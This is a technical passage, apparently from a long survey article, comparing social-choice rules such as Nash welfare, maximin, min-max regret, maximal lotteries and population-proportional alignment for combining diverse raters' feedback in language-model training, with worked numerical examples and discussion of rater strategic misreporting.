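Nash welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining uses a product of gains. Halpern and colleagues illustrate Nash welfare with two responses. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, so the first has higher Nash welfare.

For the running example, let q be X's share of the responses. Group A gets 4 + 6q and group B gets 5 − 4q, so the policy should maximise

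0.6 · log(4 + 6q) + 0.4 · log(5 − 4q)

The derivative is zero when 3.6/(4 + 6q) = 1.6/(5 − 4q), which gives q = 11.6/24, or about 48%. Group A then gets 6.9 and group B gets 3.1. Compared with the utilitarian answer, A loses 3.1 points and B gains 2.1. Under the maximin answer, A would lose another 2.3 points and B would gain another 1.5.

There is a good argument for stopping in between. Shifting a little probability towards any response y can't improve on the best policy, and working out the derivative shows that this means

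Σᵤ wᵤ · rᵤ(y) / Rᵤ ≤ 1

If no reward is negative, each term in the sum is also at most 1, so Rᵤ ≥ wᵤ · rᵤ(y) for every response y. Each group therefore gets at least its share of the highest reward it could have had. Group A's guarantee is 60% of 10, or 6, and group B's is 40% of 5, or 2. Nash welfare meets both guarantees, but the utilitarian rule gives B only 1 and maximin gives A only 4.6.

These figures depend on where zero lies on each group's scale. Park and colleagues mention a version by other researchers that measures each group's reward from its lowest possible value. In the running example, that value is 0 for group A (from response Z) and 1 for group B (from response X). The policy would then maximise 0.6 · log(4 + 6q) + 0.4 · log(4 − 4q), which cuts X's share from 48% to 33%. The developer therefore has to know what a reward of zero means to each group.

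The result also depends on when the developer applies the rule. Park and colleagues combine the groups' rewards for each response, then train the policy on the combined reward. With Nash welfare, X scores 10^0.6 × 1^0.4, or 4.0, and Y scores 4.4. Without a KL penalty, the policy would always produce Y, and group A's reward would be 4 instead of 6.9.

### Do these arguments apply to chatbot answers?

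Rawls's theory is about what he called the basic structure of society, and he warned that its scope is limited. The difference principle also compares people's primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which they need whatever else they want, rather than their satisfaction. One reason, Rawls explains in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), is that adults bear some responsibility for their tastes. Otherwise people who were hard to please would have a claim on everyone else.

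Maximin training and the difference principle can lead to opposite choices, as in the Pell Grant example. Compared with leaving the grant out, mentioning it lowers the score for richer students by 1 point and raises it for poorer students by 10. Maximin training would favor leaving it out, because the lowest group score is −1 with the mention and 0 without it. But the poorer students have the least income and opportunity, so someone applying the difference principle would mention the grant.

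Defenders of maximin can answer that some uses of AI affect people's life prospects. If a benefits office or a school relies on a model that consistently serves one group badly, the harm resembles the lasting losses Rawls had in mind. Rawls also argued that a fair division should win the willing cooperation of everyone, including those who do less well, and a company that wants a minority to keep using its product has a similar reason to serve that minority well. These replies support protecting people from serious, repeated harm, but they give little reason to apply maximin when raters disagree about the tone of a poem.

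**How the groups are drawn.** A society has one worst-off person, barring ties, but each way of dividing a pool of raters gives a different set of groups, with its own worst-off group. Suppose half the raters are native English speakers and half are learners, with equal numbers of younger and older people in each half. Response P is full of idioms and is worth 8 to native speakers and 2 to learners. Response Q is plain and is worth 4 to everyone.

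| Grouping | Lowest group average under P | Lowest group average under Q | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 5 | 4 | P |
| Younger and older | 5 | 4 | P |
| Native speakers and learners | 2 | 4 | Q |

The developer has changed how people are grouped, but their preferences are the same. The utilitarian rule picks P however the developer divides people, because the size-weighted average is always 5 against 4. The Nash welfare result, like the maximin result, depends on the grouping. Nash welfare gives P all the time when the groups are younger and older people, and half the time when they are native speakers and learners.

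Another problem with giving every group equal weight in Nash welfare is that splitting a group changes the result. In the running example, equal weights would give A 5.8 and B 3.8. If the developer split A into two identical halves and counted each as a group, A would get 7.7 and B 2.6. Weighting groups by size prevents this, and maximin isn't affected either, because copies of a group don't change the minimum.

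Treating each rater as a group of one avoids the need to draw groups, but the rater who seems worst off may then only have the least accurate reward model. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lower of two errors averages 0.6 standard deviations below zero, and the lowest of 100 averages 2.5 below. A more practical answer is to choose the groups for stated reasons before training, then check whether the result holds under other reasonable groupings. In the example, that check would show that language matters and age doesn't, which is useful to know whichever rule is used.

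**Harmful preferences.** A group can also be worst off because it wants something that others should not have to put up with. Suppose 1% of raters value answers that demean an ethnic minority at 10 and civil answers at 0, while everyone else values civil answers at 8 and demeaning ones at 0. The maximin policy gives demeaning answers 44% of the time, the rate at which both groups get the same average reward, 4.4. Nash welfare weighted by group size gives them 1% of the time, and the utilitarian rule never does.

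The utilitarian rule is safe here only because the group is small, so a better solution is to decide which preferences count before combining them, as both traditions do. Harsanyi, in another essay in the Sen and Williams collection, excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Rawls holds that people have no claim to the enjoyment they take in others having less liberty. A developer can do the same by setting fixed rules about what the model will not write, whatever the raters prefer.

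This moves the hard decision to whoever writes the rules. Hardly anyone would defend the demeaning answers, but a conservative religious group and a sexual minority may each regard the other's preferences as harmful. If the developer excludes one of them, that group loses the protection maximin was supposed to provide. Any exclusion should therefore cover specific content rather than everything a group wants, and the developer should give reasons that people outside the company can examine.

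### What researchers recommend

Most writing on social choice and alignment does not endorse a single rule. In the 2024 position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues urge developers to use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it. An and Du suggest using conditions such as anonymity both as design requirements and as tests of the finished system. They warn that a condition built into training only as a penalty can be violated without anyone noticing.

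Halpern and colleagues want choices to be explicit rather than hidden, and they note that a reward model with good properties doesn't guarantee a policy that has them. The important test is what each group receives from the trained model. In the running example, a developer who checked only the combined reward model would find Nash welfare correctly applied to each response, but would miss that the policy gives group A only 4 instead of the guaranteed 6.

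## Can groups' rewards be compared, and can raters exploit the comparison?

In the running example, the maximin policy gives both groups a reward of 4.6. These rewards come from separate reward models, and adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choices. We therefore can't tell from raters' choices whether 4.6 means the same to both groups, or whether the policy treats them equally.

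Suppose the developer adds 3 to all of group B's rewards, so that X, Y and Z are worth 4, 8 and 5 to its members. The new rewards fit B's choices exactly as well as the old ones. If the policy gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, group A still gets 4 + 6p on average, but group B now gets 8 − 4p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, so the maximin policy gives X 40% of the time instead of 10%.

For any c between −1 and 9, adding c instead of 3 to B's rewards makes X's share (1 + c)/10, so the share can be anything from 0 to 1. A developer who has only raters' choices could therefore defend any mix of X and Y as the maximin solution. The utilitarian rule doesn't have this problem, because adding c to B's rewards raises every response's average by 0.4c, and X stays 2 points ahead of Y.

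### What each rule has to compare

Since the 1970s, economists have classified rules by which comparisons between people they require. Comparing levels means judging who is worse off, for instance that a member of B who gets X is worse off than a member of A who gets Y. Comparing differences means judging who gains or loses more when the policy moves from one response to another.

| What the developer can compare across groups | Changes to the rewards that make no difference | Rules this permits |
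|---|---|---|
| Neither levels nor differences | A separate constant and a separate positive factor for each group | Voting rules, and Nash welfare measured from a fixed reference point |
| Differences only | A separate constant for each group, one factor for all | Utilitarian rule, min-max regret |
| Levels only | Any increasing formula, the same for all groups | Maximin and leximin, for choosing a single response |
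| Both | One constant and one factor for all | All of the above, and maximin for policies that mix responses |

Maximin appears in two rows because a policy's reward is an average over responses, which depends on the size of the differences between rewards. Squaring all the rewards in the running example would preserve every comparison of levels but change the maximin share of X from 10% to 8%.

The top row is very restrictive. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, for three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the result still holds if the rule also uses how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as it can't compare those strengths between people. Voting rules avoid the theorem by giving up one of its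 conditions. The Borda count, for example, lets a third option affect how two others rank against each other.

Bradley–Terry data belongs at best in the "differences only" row. It can support the utilitarian rule, but maximin needs information about reward levels from another source.

### Where the zero and the unit come from

Every maximin implementation sets a zero for each group, even if nobody chose it. Several common conventions for setting it give very different results in the running example.

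| Convention | What it assumes | Share of X under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Z is worth 0 to each group | Both groups are equally well off with Z | 0% |
| Each group's rewards average 0 | Both are equally well off with a random response | 30% |
| Each group's worst response is worth 0 and its best is worth 1 | Both have equally good best cases and equally bad worst cases | 38% |
| The reference model's average reward is 0 for each group, and it gives X 80% of the time and Y and Z 10% each | Both were equally well off before training | 79% |

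Making the rewards average zero is usually harmless, because it matters only when someone compares rewards across groups. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) does it for each cluster of users to estimate which items that cluster prefers, and shifting all of a cluster's rewards by a constant doesn't change those preferences. Measuring rewards from the reference model has a clearer meaning, because each group's reward becomes its gain from training. But if the reference model already favours one group, that group keeps its advantage, which is why X's share is so high in the last row.

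*SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that raters' choices don't determine what constant to add to each group's rewards. It relies on its linear reward model to make the groups comparable. This model has no free constant, because every group's reward is zero for a response whose features are all zero. However, the features are a language model's internal numbers, and their zero point doesn't correspond to anything about people. Adding a fixed amount to one feature of every response would leave all choices unchanged but shift each group's rewards by a different amount, depending on how much weight the group puts on that feature.

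Better data on how strongly people prefer things doesn't determine reward levels either. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns preference strength but still determines rewards only up to a constant. It also warns that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data can't show whether a poem is worth more than a program. Comparing groups of people poses a similar problem, since no rater compares their own situation with another person's.

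Comparing reward differences across groups requires a common unit. The Bradley–Terry model bases this unit on the noise in people's choices, so a difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. Using this unit across groups assumes that they all choose equally carefully. Suppose members of group A are in a hurry and pick X over Y 92% of the time instead of 99.8%. Their fitted rewards would shrink to 40% of their true size, and the utilitarian rule would switch from X to Y, even though A's real preferences haven't changed.

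Normalising each group's rewards to a common range avoids the problem of noise. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) defends normalisation partly on grounds of fairness. Without it, the utilitarian rule favours people whose numbers are large, and the egalitarian rule favours people whose numbers are small. Letting everyone spread a total of 1 over the options is a bit like giving each person one vote. However, a person with a great deal at stake then counts no more than someone who hardly cares. In the running example, if each group's worst and best rewards are set to 0 and 1, the utilitarian rule picks Y, with an average of 0.64 against 0.60 for X.

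The choice of scale can determine the rule for combining people's utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) starts from a change that counts as equally valuable to everyone. If that change adds a fixed amount to each person's utility, the rule is to sum utilities. If it raises everyone's gains over a common worst outcome by the same percentage, the rule is to sum the logarithms of those gains, which is Nash welfare. A family of other rules lies between these two cases.

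### Min-max regret

Min-max regret keeps maximin's concern for the group that does worst but needs no comparison of levels. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus what it gets from the shared one:

Rᵤ(π) = E[rᵤ under πᵤ] − E[rᵤ under π]

where πᵤ is the best policy for group u alone. The rule makes the largest regret as small as possible. Adding a constant to a group's rewards raises both terms equally, so the constant cancels.

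In the running example, group A could get 10 from its own policy and group B could get 5 from its own. If X's share is p, A's regret is 10 − (4 + 6p) = 6 − 6p, and B's is 5 − (5 − 4p) = 4p. These are equal at p = 0.6, so the policy gives X 60% of the time. Each group then falls 2.4 short of its best outcome, with rewards of 7.6 for A and 2.6 for B. The share is 60% because A has 6 points at stake and B has 4, regardless of the groups' sizes.

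The rule still needs a common unit for the groups' rewards. If B's rewards were twice as large, X's share would fall to 43%. The rule also treats groups as equally well off when each has its own favourite policy, which is a moral assumption. A group that is badly served by every available response has little regret, so it gets little protection, whereas maximin would put it first.

Regret can also depend on responses the policy never gives. Suppose the developer adds a response W, worth 12 to group A and −5 to group B. Group A's best possible reward rises to 12, so its regret under any mix of X and Y rises by 2. The new solution gives X 80% of the time and never uses W. The developer therefore has to decide which responses a group can reasonably feel it has missed.

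Chidambaram and colleagues turned min-max regret into a training method. Their clustering algorithm first estimates each rater's probability of belonging to each group and trains a separate policy for each group. The method then uses the DPO formula to calculate each group's rewards from its policy. The formula leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, but this constant cancels out of the regret.

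1. Give all groups equal weight.
2. Weight each rater's comparisons by the current weights of the groups the rater probably belongs to, and train the shared policy on them with DPO for a few batches.
3. Estimate each group's regret, set its weight in proportion to e^(step size × regret), and return to step 2.

With a step size of 1, groups with regrets of 2 and 1 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. This weighting is a shortcut, because the exact method would have to generate new responses continually and keep every group's policy in memory. The practical version changes how much each group's comparisons count and then pools them as usual.

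In one test, simulated raters answered survey questions according to real poll results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. In another, simulated raters with made-up personalities chose the phrases that suited them. The table shows the largest regret of any group.

| Policy | National opinions | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO on everyone's comparisons | 3.18 | 4.14 |
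| Even mix of the groups' policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the method cut the largest regret by 46% on national opinions but only by 17% on personalities, where another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. On national opinions, only Mexico still had regret above zero. The calculation counts negative regret as zero, so the other groups did not necessarily get their own best policy. Regret can be negative because the KL penalty also limits a group's own policy, so another policy can sometimes give that group a higher reward.

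These numbers come from the rewards implied by the trained policies, so they show that the algorithm reduces the quantity it was designed to reduce. They are weaker evidence that people would be more satisfied. The comparison also leaves out maximin training, so it can't show which of the two rules is better for the groups.

### Improving the policy for every group

Another approach avoids comparisons between people and accepts only changes that leave everyone at least as well off. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) requires the new policy to stochastically dominate the starting one for every user. That is, each user's average reward must not decrease, whichever rewards we assign that fit their ranking of the responses. Equivalently, for every place in a user's ranking, the new policy must give at least as much probability as before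 to the responses at or above that place.

In the running example, both groups rank Y above Z, but they disagree about X. If the starting policy gives each response a third of the time, all of Z's probability can move to Y, but X's share must stay the same. The new policy gives X a third of the time and Y two thirds of the time. Group A's reward rises from 4.67 to 6, and group B's rises from 2.67 to 3.67. Shifting or rescaling either group's rewards would not change this policy.

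The training method applies the same idea to batches of sampled outputs. It goes through the users in random order and moves probability to each user's favourite output from outputs that everybody ranks below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Two users wanted short paths, but only one also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The table gives the average change in reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward.

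| Method | First user | Second user | Equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a weighted combination of true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 |
| Self-play preference optimisation | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 |
| Stochastically dominant preference optimisation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

Only the new method helped both users, though self-play, which trains the policy by comparing its own outputs, achieved a larger combined gain. Two users can agree on many improvements, but in a large pool, one rater who carelessly ranked Z above Y would block the only improvement available in the running example.

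The method also preserves whatever balance the starting policy had between people who disagree. If the starting policy gave X 80% of the time, the improved policy would too, because any change in X's share would hurt one of the groups.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, allow more movement. They maximise average reward while keeping each person's reward above a floor, such as what that person would get from random responses. In the running example, this floor is 4.67 for group A and 2.67 for group B. The best policy within those limits gives X 58% of the time, so A gets 7.5 and B gets exactly its floor. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which policy is best, because that group's floor rises by the same amount.

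They computed the effects of such floors for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without floors, both the utilitarian policy and pooled RLHF left some people worse off than random responses would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of the reduction. A developer could also set everyone's floor at the highest minimum that any policy can achieve. This gives the maximin policy with the best average, but that common floor again requires levels that can be compared between people.

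### How raters can gain by misreporting

All these rules assume that raters report their real preferences. Under maximin, a group gains by appearing worse off. If group A in the running example could report rewards 3 points too low, X's share would rise from 10% to 40%, just as it did when the developer added 3 to B's rewards. A's true reward would rise from 4.6 to 6.4. A could get X every time by reporting rewards 9 points too low.

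Raters who only compare responses can't report a reward level directly, but they can distort the differences between rewards. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two responses. Response A is worth 0.5 to both raters, while response B is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. Maximin picks A because its lowest reward is higher. The first rater then pretends to dislike a feature of A, which lowers A's apparent reward for that rater to 0. Since B's lowest apparent reward is still 0.375, maximin then picks B, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

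A single rater can manipulate a minimum rule by exaggerating, however many other raters there are. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters report how strongly they favour each of two answers, as probabilities. All but one report 20% for the first answer and 80% for the second, while the remaining rater's true preference is 60% and 40%. The minimum rule takes the lowest number for each answer and rescales the two to sum to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest numbers are 20% and 40%, which become 33% and 67%. If the remaining rater instead reports 87% and 13%, the lowest numbers are 20% and 13%, which become about 60% and 40%, as that rater wanted.

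Groups can also gain by exaggerating under min-max regret and reward floors. A group can overstate the value of its favourite response, which increases its apparent regret, or understate the value of a response it dislikes. If group B reported that X was worth −10 instead of 1, the floor based on random responses would limit X to 40% instead of 58%.

Under Borda, a group gains by ranking its strongest rival last. Pooled training in the running example picks Y by a narrow margin. If members of group A always claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's score would fall from 0.68 to 0.39 and X would win, giving them 10 instead of 4. They normally pick Z over Y about 2% of the time. Raising that to 11% would be enough for X to win, and would be hard to tell from ordinary carelessness.

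The utilitarian rule can also fail badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which many raters mildly prefer one response and a single rater slightly prefers another, which also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The lone rater can outweigh everyone else by claiming to care about that feature as much as the model allows, which reduces the average reward almost to zero.

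The risk that raters will exploit the comparison depends on who they are. Contractors who will never use the product have little reason to lie about their tastes. Members of an organised group who rate a public chatbot's answers on politics have more reason to lie, and they can coordinate.

### Paying for truthful feedback

One remedy is to charge raters for the effect their reports have on others. Park and colleagues do this by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Suppose two people would pay 2 and 3 dollars to get Y instead of X, and a third would pay 6 to get X instead. X wins by 6 to 5, and the third person pays 5, the amount the others lose by not getting Y. Reporting 10 instead of 6 would change neither the outcome nor the payment. If X were worth only 4 to the third person, reporting 10 would secure X but cost 5, so it would be better to report 4.

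In Park and colleagues' version, raters report probabilities for the possible answers, and the developer picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each rater pays an amount equal to the extra distance that their report imposes on the others. Park and colleagues prove that each rater then does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do, and that the result minimises total distance from the raters' real opinions.

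The proof assumes that raters weigh this distance against money at a known rate. It also ties each aggregation rule to its own measure of distance, and raters' dissatisfaction may not fit the measure for the rule a developer chooses. Raters with unusual views would tend to pay most, because their reports pull the result furthest from everyone else's. That is awkward for a method meant to include minorities. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust its payments to raters.

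*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points to older methods that pay people according to how their answers relate to others'. The simplest pays two raters when they agree. This encourages care on questions with a factual answer, but on matters of taste, a rater in the minority would earn more by guessing what the majority likes.

### Training methods that resist lying

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters sometimes achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, which is 1% for 100 raters.

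The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. By this theorem, a voting rule that can select any of three or more options is strategyproof only if one voter dictates the result. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite response worth 1, they all share a second choice worth 0.99, and all other responses are worth almost nothing to them. Picking the shared second choice gives an average of 0.99. Letting one rater dictate, even one chosen at random, gives about 0.01.

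One method does better by leaving raters a small incentive to lie and adding an assumption about what policies can do. It fits a separate linear reward model to each rater's comparisons, then takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature of the responses. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians the data allows.

Using the median limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. If five raters put weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on humour, the median is 1. If the last rater reports 300 instead of 3, the median is still 1, but the average jumps from 0.6 to 60. This protection extends to whole policies only if the developer can adjust each feature independently of the others. That is a strong assumption because features are often linked. For example, more detailed answers are usually longer.

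With d features and n comparisons from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. The loss of average reward has a bound with two terms, which scale as

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

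The first term also depends on an overly broad lemma, that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of raters grows. This is true when tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but it can fail when they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the median effect of showing the information is −1 however many users take part, while the average is 1.2, so the median method would leave the information out. The method protects against one rater who exaggerates, but it does so by ignoring how strongly all raters feel, including those who tell the truth.

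Wojtowicz and colleagues find strategyproof methods that don't make one person a dictator by restricting the problem. In their setting, the model faces many questions, each with two possible responses, and a person's total reward is the sum of their rewards across questions. The developer can settle each question by a vote that records only which response each person prefers. As long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen, nobody can gain by lying, because people can't exaggerate their preferences and a false vote on one question can't help them on another.

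One such method answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. If every rater in the running example names their favourite response, the method gives X 60% of the time and Y 40%. The groups then get rewards of 7.6 and 2.6, which happen to match those under min-max regret. The developer never has to compare the groups' rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model can reproduce these results, at least approximately, so the developer doesn't need to store a model for each rater.

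When training and deployment involve the same questions, pooled RLHF gives people the same average rewards as following a random rater's choice on each question. Whether group A gains by ranking Y below Z, as it did in the earlier example, depends on how the policy uses the Borda scores. If the policy gives each response with probability proportional to its score, the lie replaces some of Y with Z and lowers A's average reward from 6.2 to 5.4. Lying helps when a small β makes the policy give the top-scoring response nearly every time.

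Following a random rater can greatly reduce the average gain when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else. In the Pell Grant example, this method would show the information only 20% of the time, for an average gain of 0.24 instead of 1.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in the worst case, though it was modest in their data on chatbot responses, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. But they measured preference strength by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices, so someone who chose carelessly would appear to have less at stake.

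## Can votes be combined without comparing rewards?

A voting rule uses only which response each rater prefers, so a developer who applies one doesn't have to decide whether a reward of 5 means the same to group A as to group B. Pooled training already works this way, because it ranks responses by their Borda scores. Other voting rules settle disagreement differently, and theorists have worked out how much average reward these rules can lose because they don't measure how strongly raters feel.

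### Majority cycles

The simplest voting rule picks the response that beats every other response in a majority vote, known as the Condorcet winner. In the running example that is X, which beats Y by 61 to 39 and Z by 71 to 29. But some sets of votes have no such winner. Suppose three raters rank three responses like this:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | F | G |
| 2 | F | G | E |
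| 3 | G | E | F |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer E to F, raters 1 and 2 prefer F to G, and raters 2 and 3 prefer G to E. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever response the model gives, two of the three raters would have preferred the same alternative.

No set of rewards can match such votes, so a pooled reward model would give all three responses the same reward here. When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the model gives the highest reward to one response even though most raters prefer another response to it.

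### Maximal lotteries

A policy can mix responses instead of picking one winner. One such mix is a maximal lottery, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras and later work by Peter Fishburn, and note that others have since rediscovered it under different names.

Let the margin M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. Draw y from a lottery p and z from a rival lottery q. Then p is a maximal lottery if

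E[M(y, z)] ≥ 0 for every rival q

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always gives that response. In the three-rater cycle, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives E, it ties when it draws E, loses when it draws F and wins when it draws G, so it wins as often as it loses.

When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities differ too. Suppose E beats F by 60 to 40, F beats G by 60 to 40, and G beats E by 70 to 30. The maximal lottery gives E 25% of the time, F 50% and G 25%. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, if E's win over F grows to 70 to 30, E's probability falls from 25% to 20%. G gains instead, because F, which beats G, now loses to E by more.

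Adding an exact copy of X splits X's probability between the two copies and changes nothing else, whereas under Borda a paraphrase could change the winner. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a nearly identical response can still shift the lottery, however close the match.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2024 and called it Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of a reward model, the developer fits a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts how often raters would choose the first. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

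max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. For a single prompt without a KL penalty, the solution is the maximal lottery. A language model has too many possible responses for us to compute this lottery directly, so training approaches it through self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself.

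Like the maximin rule over groups, the formula contains a maximum and a minimum, but its minimum is over rival policies, so it does not refer to the worst-off group. Each vote comes from the whole pool, so a policy can be unbeatable even if a large minority dislikes everything it produces.

This happens in the running example. X beats both other responses, so Nash learning always gives X. Group A gets 10 and group B gets 1, the same as under the utilitarian rule. Maximin over groups would give each group 4.6.

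A KL penalty softens the result. In the penalised game each player pays for moving away from the reference model, and the solution gives every response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/β)

where P(y ≻ π) is how often y beats the policy itself. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the policy gives X 70% of the time, Y 27% and Z 3%. Group A then gets 8.0 and group B gets 2.1. Pooled training with the same β and reference model gave Y 69% of the time.

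Without the penalty, tiny changes in the population can reverse the policy. If group A's share of the raters fell from 51% to 49%, Nash learning would switch from always giving X to always giving Y.

Developers also have to estimate the vote shares. Suppose X beats Y by 51 to 49 in 1,000 comparisons. The standard error is 1.6 points, so Y could easily be ahead in the wider population. Nash learning would still give X every time. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this fragile consensus. In their version, the opponent chooses the rival policy and also the true vote shares, which must be within a set distance of the estimates. If X's true share could be anywhere from 49% to 53%, the safest policy without a KL penalty gives X 75% of the time and Y 25%.

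Finding the safest policy exactly is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with bounded error. On film-review text rated by groups with different tastes, raters preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary Nash-trained one under most of the altered vote shares. AI judges also preferred its summaries in five of six test set-ups. The method protects against mistaken estimates, but it does little for a minority once the majority is clear.

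### Population-proportional alignment

A policy could give each response in rough proportion to the share of raters whose favourite it is, instead of always giving the one a narrow majority prefers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this population-proportional alignment. Picking a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite response would achieve it exactly, but the developer would need to know each rater's favourite, which pairwise votes don't reveal.

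The votes do set a limit, though. If 61% of raters prefer X to Y, then Y can be the favourite of at most 39%. The method computes this limit for every response and makes the probabilities proportional to it:

u(y) = the lowest of P(y ≻ z) over all other responses z

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of all the limits)

In the running example, the limits are 0.61 for X, 0.39 for Y and 0.03 for Z. The policy gives X 59% of the time, Y 38% and Z 3%, so group A gets 7.4 and group B gets 2.6. Z appears only because raters in the example sometimes choose against their own preferences. Kim and colleagues assume that raters never do this, in which case the policy would give X exactly 60% of the time and Y 40%.

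They prove that the method satisfies four conditions:

- **Monotonicity.** A response that moves up in raters' rankings never loses probability.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every rater prefers one response to another, the policy favours the preferred one.
- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every response gets at least some positive fraction α of the share of raters who like it best.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** By misreporting, a group with a share w of the raters can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2.

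Borda and maximal lotteries both violate the last two, and maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, as E's falling probability in the cycle illustrates. The limit on manipulation is loose, since a group with 20% of the raters could in principle get its favourite response 60% of the time. But a group that is not a majority can't push its favourite above 50% if that response's limit u is at most one half.

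The developer can check how proportional the result is, because α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits. This lower bound is 97% in the running example, but much lower for the earlier population in which half the people like long answers best, half like short ones best, and everyone ranks the medium answer second. If people always follow their rankings, every comparison is a tie, so all three limits are 0.5 and the policy gives each answer a third of the time. The long and short answers then get only two thirds of their proper share, and the medium answer gets a third although nobody likes it best. No method based on pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population with M responses, and with three responses that maximum is also two thirds.

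Proportionality also conflicts with always picking the Condorcet winner, because doing so gives no share to the favourites of the other raters. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by setting a parameter s, with π(y) proportional to u(y) · e^(s·u(y)). In the running example, raising s from 0 to 10 increases X's share from 59% to 93%.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The language-model tests used simulated preferences about colours and about the expertise level and style of answers. The table compares the method at s = 0 with pooled training for films and with DPO for the language-model tests. The win rate is the chance that a rater prefers the trained policy's response to a baseline response. The baseline was a random choice for films and the untrained model for the language-model tests.

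| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, comparison method | α, proportional | α, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 points on films and 24 on colours. Some loss is unavoidable, because a policy raises its win rate by concentrating on whatever most people like. On the two tests with ordinary chatbot prompts, the win rate fell by less than a point, but most of the gains on expertise were also under a point. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the model's answers into groups, and they think errors in that sorting hid part of the effect. Even a perfect score would have a limited meaning because the method considers only first choices, so a group whose favourite appears 40% of the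 time may still hate the other 60% of answers.

The proportional method was also harder to manipulate on films. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under pooled training, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with s = 1.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

A developer who wants to keep an ordinary reward model can change its voting rule by changing the loss function. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes smooth losses for the classic Copeland and Kemeny rules. Copeland counts majority wins, and Kemeny chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the running example, with 100 votes on each pair, the ranking X, Y, Z contradicts about 72 votes and Y, X, Z about 93, so Kemeny puts X first.

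Let Δ be the reward of the response a rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The Kemeny loss for that choice is

σ(−Δ/τ)

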